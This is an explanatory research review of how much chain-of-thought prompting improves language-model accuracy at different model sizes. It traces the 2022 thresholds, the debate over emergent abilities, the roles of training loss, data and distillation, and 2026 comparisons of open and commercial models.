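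The experiments were too coarse to locate a threshold precisely. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that researchers often tested only a few sizes of a given model. PaLM had no version between 8 and 62 billion parameters, LaMDA had none between 8 and 68 billion, and the GPT-3 versions went from 6.7 to 175 billion. If PaLM's gain on GSM8K began at 20 billion parameters, it would have first appeared in the results at 62 billion.

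### Problems with only one step

Wei and colleagues reported separate results for the four parts of MAWPS, the collection of mostly easier word problems. Every problem in the SingleOp part takes one operation. For example, a box holds 7 bottle caps, Linda adds 7 more, and the model has to say how many there are. In one problem from another part, MultiArith, a school cafeteria orders 42 red apples and 7 green ones for students, but only 9 students want fruit, and the model has to say how many apples are left over.

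| Model | SingleOp, direct | SingleOp, chain of thought | MultiArith, direct | MultiArith, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 41.8% | 46.6% | 4.2% | 15.8% |
| PaLM 62B | 87.9% | 85.6% | 7.3% | 73.7% |
| PaLM 540B | 94.1% | 94.1% | 42.2% | 94.7% |
| LaMDA 137B | 73.2% | 76.2% | 7.6% | 44.9% |
| GPT-3 175B | 90.9% | 88.8% | 33.8% | 91.7% |

No model gained more than 4.8 points from chain-of-thought prompting on SingleOp. The strongest models had little room to improve, but that can't be the whole explanation, because LaMDA 137B got more than a quarter of the problems wrong with direct answers and gained only 3 points. A one-step problem has no intermediate result to write down, so the written steps mostly restate the question.

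The contrast is clearest in PaLM 62B, which solved 87.9% of the one-step problems but only 7.3% of the multi-step ones when it answered directly. It could evidently do the individual operations, and writing them out let it do them one after another. In an analysis in the first version of the paper, LaMDA 137B's accuracy was also lower for equations with more operations. It evaluated 83% correctly with one operation, 36% with two and 9.5% with three.

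### Large models that lost accuracy

Chain-of-thought prompting improved the accuracy of the largest versions of LaMDA, GPT-3 and PaLM in 27 of 30 comparisons across the ten main maths and commonsense benchmarks. PaLM 540B improved on all ten. The clearest loss was on CommonsenseQA, where GPT-3 175B fell from 79.5% to 73.5%. Codex lost 4.4 points on the same benchmark. GPT-3 175B also lost half a point on StrategyQA, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

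The remaining loss was on AQuA, a set of algebra problems collected by Ling and colleagues, where LaMDA 137B's accuracy fell from 25.5% to 20.6%. The model started barely above the 20% expected from guessing, and the test had only 254 questions, so the drop probably reflects problems that were too hard for it with or without chain-of-thought prompting.

The result on CommonsenseQA is harder to dismiss, because Kojima and colleagues found a similar loss without exemplars. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt lowered the same GPT-3 model's accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. In one question, the model had to choose where a well-used toy car is likely to be, and the options included a child's room and a house. It correctly chose the child's room when it answered directly. When it wrote out its steps, it first stated that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room, but then added that a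 child's room is likely to be in a house and chose the house, which is a true answer but not the best one.

### The zero-shot instruction at different sizes

Kojima and colleagues also compared model sizes, using "Let's think step by step" instead of exemplars. On MultiArith, they tested eleven models that had, or presumably had, at most 13 billion parameters, including small versions of GPT-3 and several models that anyone could download, such as GPT-J and OPT. Adding the instruction changed each model's accuracy by between −1.7 and +0.9 points, and all eleven scored below 5% with or without it.

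The largest GPT-3 models gained a great deal, but by very different amounts:

| GPT-3 version | Direct answers | With the instruction | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci, the original | 3.3% | 19.0% | +15.7 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0% | 47.8% | +39.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7% | 78.7% | +61.0 |

The original GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and people generally assume that the two later versions do too. If so, the accuracy gain roughly quadrupled with no change in size. OpenAI had trained both later versions further to follow instructions, and used more recent data for the second of them. Kojima and colleagues had no details of the training data, so they couldn't tell from their results which part of the training made the difference.

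They also tested the three sizes of PaLM on GSM8K, which allows a comparison with Wei and colleagues' exemplars:

| Model | Gain with the instruction | Gain with exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| PaLM 62B | +3.5 | +20.3 |
| PaLM 540B | +30.5 | +39.0 |

The results of the two prompts differed most for PaLM 62B. It gained 20 points with eight worked solutions, but with the instruction alone it seemed still too small to benefit. Presumably the worked solutions gave it a pattern for breaking up a problem, which the instruction did not provide. The size at which chain-of-thought prompting began to help therefore depended on the prompt as well as on the model and the task.

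### The same problems in other languages

*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) tested PaLM and GPT-3 on 250 GSM8K problems that professional translators had put into ten other languages, with exemplars in the language of the question. The first models in each family to solve a substantial share of the problems were PaLM 62B and text-davinci-001. The PaLM result again puts the threshold between 8 and 62 billion parameters.

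For a model of fixed size, the gain from chain-of-thought prompting also depends on the language of the problems. In English, text-davinci-002 went from 16.0% with direct answers to 53.6% with chain-of-thought prompting. On the same problems in Telugu, a language spoken in southern India, it went from 0.8% to 0.4%. It scored 42.8% when Google Translate had first turned the Telugu problems into English, so the arithmetic wasn't the obstacle. PaLM 540B rose from 17.6% to 45.6% in Telugu without translation.

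### BIG-Bench Hard

Suzgun and colleagues assembled BIG-Bench Hard in 2022 from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they removed tasks that had fewer than 103 examples, had no scores from human raters, or had answers that software couldn't check by simple matching. They also removed every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater. Models, mostly answering directly, had done poorly on the remaining 23 tasks, which left plenty of room for chain-of-thought prompting to help. The average gain on these tasks will therefore tend to be larger than the average gain on BIG-Bench as a whole.

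Date Understanding is one of the 23 tasks, and Wei and colleagues report results for it at every model size. In one of their exemplars, a concert scheduled for 1 June 1943 was delayed by one day to today, and the task is to give the date ten days ago. PaLM 8B scored about 13% with or without written steps. Written steps raised PaLM 62B's score by 14.9 points and PaLM 540B's by 16.3, so most of the improvement was already present at 62 billion parameters. LaMDA 137B, which has more than twice as many parameters as PaLM 62B, gained 5.3 points.

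## Why small models gained nothing, and what changed

Small models gained little from chain-of-thought prompting in 2022 because they got too many of the steps wrong. One wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong, so writing out the steps helps only once a model is fairly reliable at each of them. Researchers disagree about whether this reliability improves suddenly as models grow. It also depends on training, and developers have since raised it in small models by training them on far more text, on worked solutions, and on solutions that larger models wrote.

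### Mistakes in the written steps

To see why larger models wrote better chains, Wei and colleagues sorted 45 wrong solutions by PaLM 62B according to what it would take to correct them. Twenty had errors in understanding the question, 18 left out one step, and the other 7 had errors such as invented facts, repetition and misplaced numbers. PaLM 540B's answers to the same problems avoided a substantial share of all three kinds of error.

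In one problem that PaLM 62B misunderstood, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces, and the task is to find how many pieces she gets. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. PaLM 540B converted 4 feet to 48 inches, then divided by 6 and answered 8. In another problem, where PaLM 62B skipped a step, a $40 grocery bill has a 25% fee, a $3 delivery charge and a $4 tip added to it. PaLM 62B reached $53 but left out the tip.

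PaLM 62B got 29.9% of GSM8K right and PaLM 540B got 56.9%, so the larger model must have corrected at least 38% of the smaller one's errors. That would be true whatever caused the errors, so the comparison is weaker evidence about causes than it might seem. It is more useful to know that larger models corrected more than one kind of mistake, not just errors in arithmetic.

Wei and colleagues had already sorted 50 wrong GSM8K solutions by LaMDA 137B in a similar way:

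| What was wrong | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Only the arithmetic | 4 |
| A wrong number in an otherwise sound argument | 8 |
| One missing step | 11 |
| Larger faults, nearly all involving a misunderstanding | 27 |

Another 17 of the 50 chains contained arithmetic errors along with other errors. Nearly half of the chains were close to correct. A model can therefore score only 14.3% while being one small correction away from the right answer on many problems.

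Lists of errors made by the best models no longer include arithmetic. *Scheherazade* (2024), which tested GPT-4o and o1-preview on word problems chained together, found no calculation errors. The most common errors were misunderstandings.

### Three failures of smaller models

Wei and colleagues also describe three ways in which small models went wrong, though they didn't count how often each occurred.

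Small models often couldn't apply a pattern to new names or numbers. In the test that asks for the last letters of the words in a name, the exemplars spell out the whole procedure, but PaLM 8B got fewer than one in five two-word names right. The much larger LaMDA 137B made a similar mistake on the coin puzzle. Neither Kristian nor Dallas flips the coin, but the model wrote that Kristian had. It then followed the exemplar, writing that one is an odd number and concluding that the coin was tails up.

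Small models were also bad at arithmetic, even when it wasn't part of a word problem. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites earlier results for three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

Finally, small models often failed to give an answer that software could read, because they repeated themselves or drifted off topic. This probably explains scores far below chance, such as the smallest GPT-3's 0.9% on StrategyQA.

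### Supplying correct arithmetic

Wei and colleagues separated arithmetic errors from other errors by running the finished chains through a Python program that recomputed each equation and carried the corrected result into later ones. For example, LaMDA had written 3 × 25 × 8 = 300, which the program would correct to 600. The program couldn't fix a chain that used the wrong equation for the problem.

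| Accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting | GSM8K | GSM8K, sums corrected | MAWPS | MAWPS, sums corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.4% | 6.9% | 19.1% | 42.7% |
| LaMDA 137B | 14.3% | 17.8% | 57.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-3 175B | 46.9% | 49.6% | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| PaLM 540B | 56.9% | 58.6% | 93.3% | 93.5% |

Arithmetic errors caused many of UL2's wrong answers on the easier MAWPS problems. Correcting the arithmetic more than doubled its score, so UL2 had miscalculated over half of the problems it had set up correctly. On GSM8K, the same correction raised its score by 2.5 points. UL2 still missed 93% of the problems because it had used the wrong operations or left some out.

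The test also shows how much the threshold depends on what counts as the method. UL2 scored 16.6% on MAWPS with direct answers, so its gain was 2.5 points without the calculator and 26.1 with it. That is more than LaMDA 137B gained on the same problems without one. (The comparison is a little unfair to direct answers, which contain no equations for a calculator to correct.)

### How errors build up along a chain

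A simple model shows why modest improvements in each step can have a large effect on the final score. Suppose a problem takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p. Then:

Accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting = pⁿ

If a model gets each of n steps right with probability p, and its accuracy with direct answers is d, the gain from chain-of-thought prompting is pⁿ − d, which is positive only when p is greater than d^(1/n). For a four-step problem and direct accuracy of 5%, a model that gets each step right about 47% of the time (0.05^(1/4)) does equally well with chain-of-thought or direct answers.

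| Chance of getting each step right | Accuracy over four steps | Gain over 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.6% | −2.4 points |
| 0.47 | 5% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 32% | +27 points |
| 0.87 | 57% | +52 points |

The first, third and fourth rows roughly resemble the GSM8K scores of PaLM 8B, 62B and 540B, which were 4.1%, 29.9% and 56.9%. Raising the reliability of each step from 0.40 to 0.75, slightly less than double, multiplies the final score by twelve. Accuracy when answering directly also rises with size, so the actual gains are smaller than in the table.

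The model also accounts for the results on one-step problems. When n = 1, p and d are about equal, so there is little to gain. The model also predicts that longer problems need more reliable steps. With direct-answer accuracy still at 5%, going from four steps to eight raises the break-even value of p from 0.47 to 0.69.

The formula pⁿ assumes that every step is equally hard, errors are independent, the model never corrects a mistake, and two mistakes never cancel out. These assumptions are clearly false in detail. Independence matters most. If a model gets every step right on half of the problems and every step wrong on the rest, it scores 50%, but the formula predicts 6% for four-step problems. Real errors probably cluster like this to some extent, because a model that misreads a question tends to get several steps wrong. Self-correction also raises the score above pⁿ, and it is routine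 in the many reasoning models that check their work.

The formula fails a rough check against the last-letter test. PaLM 62B got about 85% of two-word names right, which would imply about 78% for three words and 72% for four, but it scored 59.6% and 13.4%. On names longer than those in the exemplars, the model also had to extend the pattern, and p evidently fell. The formula is useful for understanding the shape of the 2022 results, but not for predicting a score.

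### Is the threshold real?

In this model, the gain rises smoothly through the threshold, from −2.4 points at p = 0.40 to +4.2 points at p = 0.55. A researcher who tests only two language models, one at 0.40 and one at 0.75, would see chain-of-thought prompting fail with the first and succeed with the second. Much of the argument over "emergent" abilities is about whether smooth progress of this kind underlies the jumps that researchers reported.

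In their paper on emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues stressed that nobody could have predicted the jumps by extrapolating from smaller models. They also considered whether scoring created the jumps. A benchmark that gives no credit for partly correct solutions can hide gradual improvement, and they named multi-step problems as a likely case. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small LaMDA models all scored at about chance, yet the larger of these models assigned higher probability to the correct answers. But three tasks still showed a jump under measures that give partial credit. They concluded that scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because it doesn't explain why the intermediate steps suddenly improve.

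Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued much more forcefully for the scoring explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Their central formula has the same form as the one above, with tokens in place of steps. If a model gets each token right with probability p and the answer has L tokens, the chance of an exact match is about p^L. As a model family grows, p can rise smoothly while exact-match accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply.

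"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether apparent jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored, using GPT-3 models of four sizes on multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. With exact-match scoring, accuracy on the longer answers appeared to jump as model size increased. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, they improved steadily. A larger set of test questions showed that the small models' accuracy was very low but above chance. In BIG-Bench, over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple-choice grading.

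Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor way to measure arithmetic. If a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724, it may have only one token wrong, but it is off by 7,000. They also point out that a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% is a large jump, even if it looks smooth on a logarithmic scale. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption is untrue and that models may well have some genuinely emergent abilities.

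On chain-of-thought prompting, the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument applies naturally to a chain, where one wrong step can make the answer wrong, although their experiments didn't test written chains. Their argument makes the steep rise in accuracy unsurprising. But the gain also changes from negative to positive as models grow, and that change is real even if p rises smoothly. Below break-even, a user who asks for steps gets fewer correct answers. Final-answer accuracy is the right measure because someone who needs the number of pieces of wire has no use for partial credit, even if it is a bad guide to what a slightly larger model will do.

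### Training loss instead of size

In another group of replies, researchers accept the thresholds but don't attribute them to model size. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. The training loss measures how poor those predictions are, as the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical q of about 11%. A developer can lower the loss by making the model bigger or training it on more text.

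In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text and tested them repeatedly during training. Models with the same loss had about the same accuracy, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, accuracy improved from the start. On the other four, including GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting and MMLU, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed.

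This explains how a threshold in loss could look like a threshold in size. When models of different sizes all train on the same number of tokens, the loss follows a formula of this type:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. The loss drops below 2.2 only once N is large enough, and the N required is smaller with more training text. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, each with up to 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens each. On GSM8K and the other three hard benchmarks, all of them stayed close to chance.

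The evidence for a threshold is weaker for chain-of-thought prompting than for MMLU. To answer Schaeffer and colleagues, Du and colleagues repeated the MMLU analysis with measures that change smoothly, such as the probability of the correct option, and the threshold remained. They did the same for C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, but not for GSM8K, where exact-match scoring could still explain the flat stretch. They also ran GSM8K only with chain-of-thought prompting, so their curves show when accuracy began to rise but can't show when it overtook the accuracy of direct answers.

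*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different setting. Models of several sizes learned to recall a sequence from earlier in their input at about the same loss, except that the smallest acquired one of the abilities involved at a slightly higher loss. But loss alone doesn't determine what a model can do. Berti and colleagues describe work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in their abilities. Loss figures also aren't comparable between models that trained on different text or split it into tokens differently, so the figure of 2.2 doesn't carry over to such models.

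Berti and colleagues review two more recent studies that help in judging how much a single curve can show. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size on counting and addition, changing only the random starting point. Near the threshold, some runs succeeded and others failed, and the share of successes rose smoothly with size. The 2022 results for chain-of-thought prompting come from individual models, not hundreds of reruns, so chance may have shifted the apparent thresholds. Sun and Wang looked at more than 5,000 published models on twelve benchmarks, including GSM8K, and found no sharp jump on any. However, pooling so many different model families would tend to blur thresholds that fall at different sizes.

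### More text for each parameter

If reliability depends on training as well as size, a small model should be able to catch up by training longer. A standard estimate of the arithmetic involved is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The token counts for the Google models below come from Wei and colleagues. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models gives about 15 trillion tokens for the whole family.

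| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training operations | Gain on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 780 billion | 98 | 3.7 × 10²² | −0.8 points |
| PaLM 62B | 780 billion | 13 | 2.9 × 10²³ | +20.3 points |
| LaMDA 137B | 674 billion | 5 | 5.5 × 10²³ | +7.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | about 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ | +76 points |

Llama 3.1 8B is the same size as PaLM 8B but took about 19 times as much computation to train, and about two and a half times as much as PaLM 62B. Measured by computation, it is well past the point where chain-of-thought prompting already worked in 2022. In the four-step model, its 85% on GSM8K corresponds to getting each step right 96% of the time, compared with 45% for PaLM 8B. (The Llama result comes from a later experiment with different prompts, so the gains aren't strictly comparable.)

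Developers have good reason to train small models this way, because they pay for training once but pay to run a model for every token it writes. An 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly an eighth as much arithmetic per token as a 62-billion-parameter model.

LaMDA 137B was trained with nearly twice as much computation as PaLM 62B but gained less from chain-of-thought prompting, so computation alone isn't enough. Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM 62B beat chance while LaMDA 137B and GPT-3 175B, both larger and trained with more computation, did not. They suggest that PaLM's training data may have been better, with more computer code and more languages than LaMDA's, and that splitting numbers into single digits may have helped. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, because each test would require training another large model.

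Developers have since chosen training text more deliberately. According to Meta, about a quarter of the tokens in Llama 3's training mixture were mathematical and reasoning text, and another 17% were code. An experiment by Gu and colleagues, summarised by Berti and colleagues, suggests why the proportions could matter. Gu's team mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The experiment only tested facts, though, and it is only a guess that methods of reasoning behave the same way.

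### Training on instructions and worked solutions

After the main training, developers usually train a model further on examples of instructions and good replies. This instruction tuning also seemed at first to work only in big models. Wei and colleagues cite an early experiment in which it lowered the accuracy of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at about 68 billion and above. Within months, another group got it to work in a model of a different design with only 11 billion parameters.

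In 2022 Chung and colleagues at Google, in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, tuned PaLM and other models on about 1,800 tasks. Nine of their data sets included written reasoning. Tuning with those nine made the models better at problems that called for a chain of thought, while tuning without them made the models worse, presumably because a model that sees only short answers during tuning learns to give short answers.

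Even after this tuning, the smallest PaLM did worse with chain-of-thought prompting on the harder mixed tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. PaLM 8B scored about 31% with it and about 36% with direct answers. Tuning had raised the direct score more than the chain-of-thought score. A few worked solutions at the end of training could teach the model the format, but they couldn't make its reasoning steps reliable.

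### Learning from larger models

Distillation trains a small model on a large model's output, so nobody has to write the solutions by hand. In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* (2023), Fu and colleagues had Codex write many solutions to each GSM8K training question and kept those that reached the right answer. They then trained models of 250 million to 11 billion parameters on these solutions. The largest model, which Chung and colleagues had already instruction-tuned, improved its accuracy on GSM8K from about 16% to 27%.

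The specialised models improved at school maths but lost most of their ability to work through BIG-Bench Hard in steps. Fu and colleagues argue that general training spreads a small model's limited capacity over many tasks, while specialising concentrates it on one. On that view, distillation in 2023 lowered the size at which chain-of-thought prompting starts to help with school maths, but not with reasoning in general.

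Newer work has trained small models on many more solutions, and much longer ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large reasoning model, and six smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's own reasoning. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters and scored 83.9% on MATH-500. The smaller models' scores are evidence that small models can now carry out many steps reliably, but they don't measure a gain from prompting, because these are reasoning models.

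DeepSeek also compared distillation with letting the smaller model learn by trial and error. It rewarded a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters for correct answers, much as it had trained R1. The model then scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The same Qwen model scored 72.6% when it was trained on R1's solutions instead.

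## What small, mid-sized and large models gain today

Chain-of-thought prompting now raises the maths accuracy of many open models by tens of points, whether they have 8 billion parameters or several hundred billion. The strongest commercial model in the main 2026 comparison seems to gain only about 3 points, partly because it often writes out its working even when users ask for the answer alone. When researchers prevented this, the prompt raised its accuracy on competition maths by 16 points. Models that already reason before they reply gain little or nothing from the prompt.

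### A comparison of 36 models

The best evidence on model size comes from Ariel and colleagues, who tested 29 publicly downloadable models of up to 35 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. They then repeated the experiment on six more models, the largest with 675 billion parameters, and on Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba. They switched off any built-in reasoning mode.

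Each model answered each of its questions with chain-of-thought prompting and again under both the requested and the forced baseline. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (the 398 problems with numerical answers), BIG-Bench Hard and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Qwen4-Max answered only a sample of 100 questions from each dataset.

Small changes in a prompt can shift accuracy, so Ariel and colleagues averaged the gains over 24 randomly drawn templates that differed in wording and layout. The choice of template mattered little. For any two templates, the model that gained more was the same in 92% to 96% of model pairs.

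The table lists gains in points, first over forced answers and then over requested answers. The medians are for the 29 models (28 on BIG-Bench Hard).

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 29 models | up to 35 billion | 59.0 / 50.6 | 43.6 / 31.0 | 23.7 / 20.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8.9 billion | 70.1 / 70.4 | 59.4 / 47.9 | 33.8 / 29.9 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 13.9 billion | 65.7 / 65.6 | 57.1 / 51.6 | 35.2 / 28.2 |
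| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 60.6 / 38.8 | 42.9 / 40.9 | 20.8 / 20.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 125 billion (10 active) | 45.8 / 56.8 | 37.4 / 47.0 | 26.7 / 27.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion (8–16 active) | 27.8 / 25.8 | 40.4 / 25.5 | 26.4 / 20.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion (41 active) | 40.6 / 40.4 | 46.5 / 40.9 | 25.7 / 23.5 |
| Qwen4-Max | not stated | 6.1 / 1.4 | 15.0 / 3.3 | 16.2 / 8.0 |

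(Qwen4-Max's figures use strict scoring, which requires the answer to be in a box. The others use lenient scoring.)

In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the accuracy of models with about 8 billion parameters on GSM8K. Ministral 3 8B now gains 70 points, the most in the table. The large models gain less on GSM8K, but still between 26 and 57 points, depending on the baseline. The six additional models' gains fell within the range of the original 29 in 22 of 24 cases across the four benchmarks. Gains were much smaller on HotpotQA, where the median was only 0.7 points over forced answers.

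### Models that reason when asked not to

For most models in the table, the two gains differ because the model didn't always follow instructions. Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it is longer than 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers on these three benchmarks. They write *w* for the share of a model's requested answers that are long. On GSM8K, *w* averaged 43% over the 29 models and ranged from 0% to 100%.

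How often models gave long answers had no simple relation to their size. Llama 3.1 8B gave long answers to 27% of GSM8K questions and Llama 3.1 70B to 41%, but Mistral Large 3 did so for fewer than 1%.

A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning. Ariel and colleagues used another language model to check 2,525 requested answers for at least one step that the question didn't already state, such as a calculation. It found such a step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500, but in at most 1% of the short ones. Most of the other long answers just added text, for example by restating the question. The 29 models therefore reasoned in a little over a quarter of their requested maths answers. They were more likely to give long answers to harder questions.

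Qwen4-Max did this far more than most models. It gave long answers to 76% of the questions on both maths benchmarks, and the judge found a reasoning step in all 80 of the long answers it read.

Telling models more firmly not to show their working makes long answers less common but doesn't eliminate them. Every GSM8K answer was long when the prompt didn't mention working, and a third were still long when it told the models not to show any under any circumstances.

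Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found the same habit in a separate set of experiments. They switched off the reasoning modes of five models, set a sixth model's to its minimum, and told all six to give the final answer directly without any reasoning. On maths problems, 62% of the replies still contained visible reasoning. Their results for three Qwen3 models on GSM8K show what this can do to a measured gain:

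| Model | Replies with the answer only | Accuracy when asked for the answer only | Accuracy with chain of thought | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.2% | 44.4% | 94.2% | +49.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.5% | 96.2% | 95.6% | −0.6 |

Only the 32-billion-parameter model followed the instruction about whether to write out its working. The small and large models wrote it out in both conditions, so for them the comparison measured almost none of the effect of chain-of-thought prompting. The last column therefore doesn't show that chain-of-thought prompting helps only mid-sized models.

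Lei and colleagues also began the answer for these models, which allows a rough estimate of the missing gains. On GSM8K and a set of competition problems combined, the first answers were right 18.6% of the time for the 4-billion-parameter model, 33.6% for the 32-billion one and 40.7% for the 235-billion one. Subtracting these figures from the average scores with chain-of-thought prompting gives gains of about 61, 50 and 45 points, so the smallest model now appears to gain the most. These gains are only approximate because the two conditions used somewhat different questions and length limits.

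OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did follow the instruction to answer without written steps on almost every question. It scored 22.7 points lower on GSM8K and 28.5 points lower on the competition problems than when it could write freely, so even a strong commercial model can still depend on written steps for maths.

### Correcting for the hidden reasoning

Ariel and colleagues propose a simple correction. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting and F its accuracy with forced answers. Suppose that its long requested answers are as accurate as its chain-of-thought answers, and its short ones as accurate as its forced answers. Its accuracy with requested answers, R, is then a weighted average:

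R = w × C + (1 − w) × F

Subtracting this from C gives the gain over requested answers:

C − R = (1 − w) × (C − F)

The baseline already includes a share *w* of the model's gain over forced answers, so chain-of-thought prompting adds only the remaining 1 − *w*.

To test this, Ariel and colleagues ran Qwen4-Max on all 398 numerical MATH-500 problems with eight of the templates. The model gave long answers to 79% of them and gained 16.0 points over forced answers. The formula predicts a gain over requested answers of (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or 3.4 points. The observed gain was 2.7 points (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9). Most of the difference between 2.7 and 16.0 therefore comes from answers in which the model wrote more than it was asked to.

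The same calculation works for some of the other models but not all:

| Model and benchmark | w | Gain over forced answers | Predicted gain over requested answers | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max, MATH-500 | 0.79 | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, MATH-500 | 0.385 | 40.4 | 24.8 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | 0.414 | 60.6 | 35.5 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3.5 125B, GSM8K | 0.003 | 45.8 | 45.7 | 56.8 |

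The formula fails on the last row because it has no term for a gain without written working. The Qwen3.5 model almost never wrote out its working, yet it scored 11 points higher when the researchers began its answer than when they asked for it.

Its assumptions are also only roughly true on average. On the MATH-500 questions that drew long requested answers from the 29 models, those answers were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the models scored 17.7% when forced to answer directly and 46.9% with chain-of-thought prompting. A long requested answer therefore brings much, but not all, of the benefit of a full chain of thought.

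### Do larger models gain more?

Kojima and colleagues reported in 2022 that the gain from chain-of-thought prompting grows with model size. Ariel and colleagues tested this on eight series among their 29 models. Each series contains different-sized models from one developer and generation, which removes many of the differences between developers. The researchers counted a series as supporting the claim if the gain tended to rise with the number of parameters.

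| Benchmark | Series in which larger models gained more, requested baseline | Forced baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The MATH-500 results appear to support the claim with one baseline, but with the other they agree with it no more often than chance. The GSM8K results don't support it with either baseline. The BIG-Bench Hard results support it most strongly, but these counts use strict scoring, and many models got the answer format wrong on that benchmark. The median gain there over forced answers is 11.2 points with strict scoring and 23.7 with lenient scoring, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from larger models following the format better.

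There are also only eight series, six of which appear to contain only two sizes. If size made no difference, at least seven of the eight would still favour larger models about 4% of the time.

GSM8K no longer shows the old pattern because small models have nearly caught up with large ones when they write out their steps. Two series show this clearly:

| Model | Forced answers | Chain of thought | Gain (points) |
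|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 25.9% | 94.0% | 68.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 36.1% | 94.8% | 58.7 |
| Qwen3 30B (3 active) | 37.3% | 95.2% | 57.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 40.3% | 94.1% | 53.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 24.3% | 94.4% | 70.1 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 29.4% | 95.1% | 65.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 (675B) | 56.2% | 96.8% | 40.6 |

Accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting now hardly changes with model size, because every model is already close to the maximum. Accuracy still rises with size when models are forced to answer directly, so larger models gain less from chain-of-thought prompting. This smaller gain doesn't show that written steps work less well in larger models, since those models can do more without them. In 2022, accuracy rose a lot with size under chain-of-thought prompting but only a little with direct answers.

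Chain-of-thought prompting still lowers the accuracy of a few small models. The smallest model lost accuracy in zero to three of the eight model series, depending on the benchmark and the baseline.

Ariel and colleagues also compared gains with ability instead of size, measuring ability by each model's accuracy with direct answers. On MATH-500, a model that scored 10 points higher with forced answers had, on average, a gain from chain-of-thought prompting over those answers that was about 10.7 points larger. With requested answers, the corresponding figure was 0.3 points, so using them as the baseline hides most of the advantage of stronger models. On GSM8K, the trend was slightly positive with forced answers and slightly negative with requested ones, but neither trend on its own was clearly different from zero.

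### Which baseline to use

In about one in five pairs of models, changing the baseline reversed which model gained more. On GSM8K, for example, Mistral Large 3 gained slightly more than Llama 3.1 70B when measured against requested answers (40.4 points to 38.8), but Llama gained far more when measured against forced answers (60.6 points to 40.6). Mistral's gain barely changed because the model almost always gave a short answer when asked for one.

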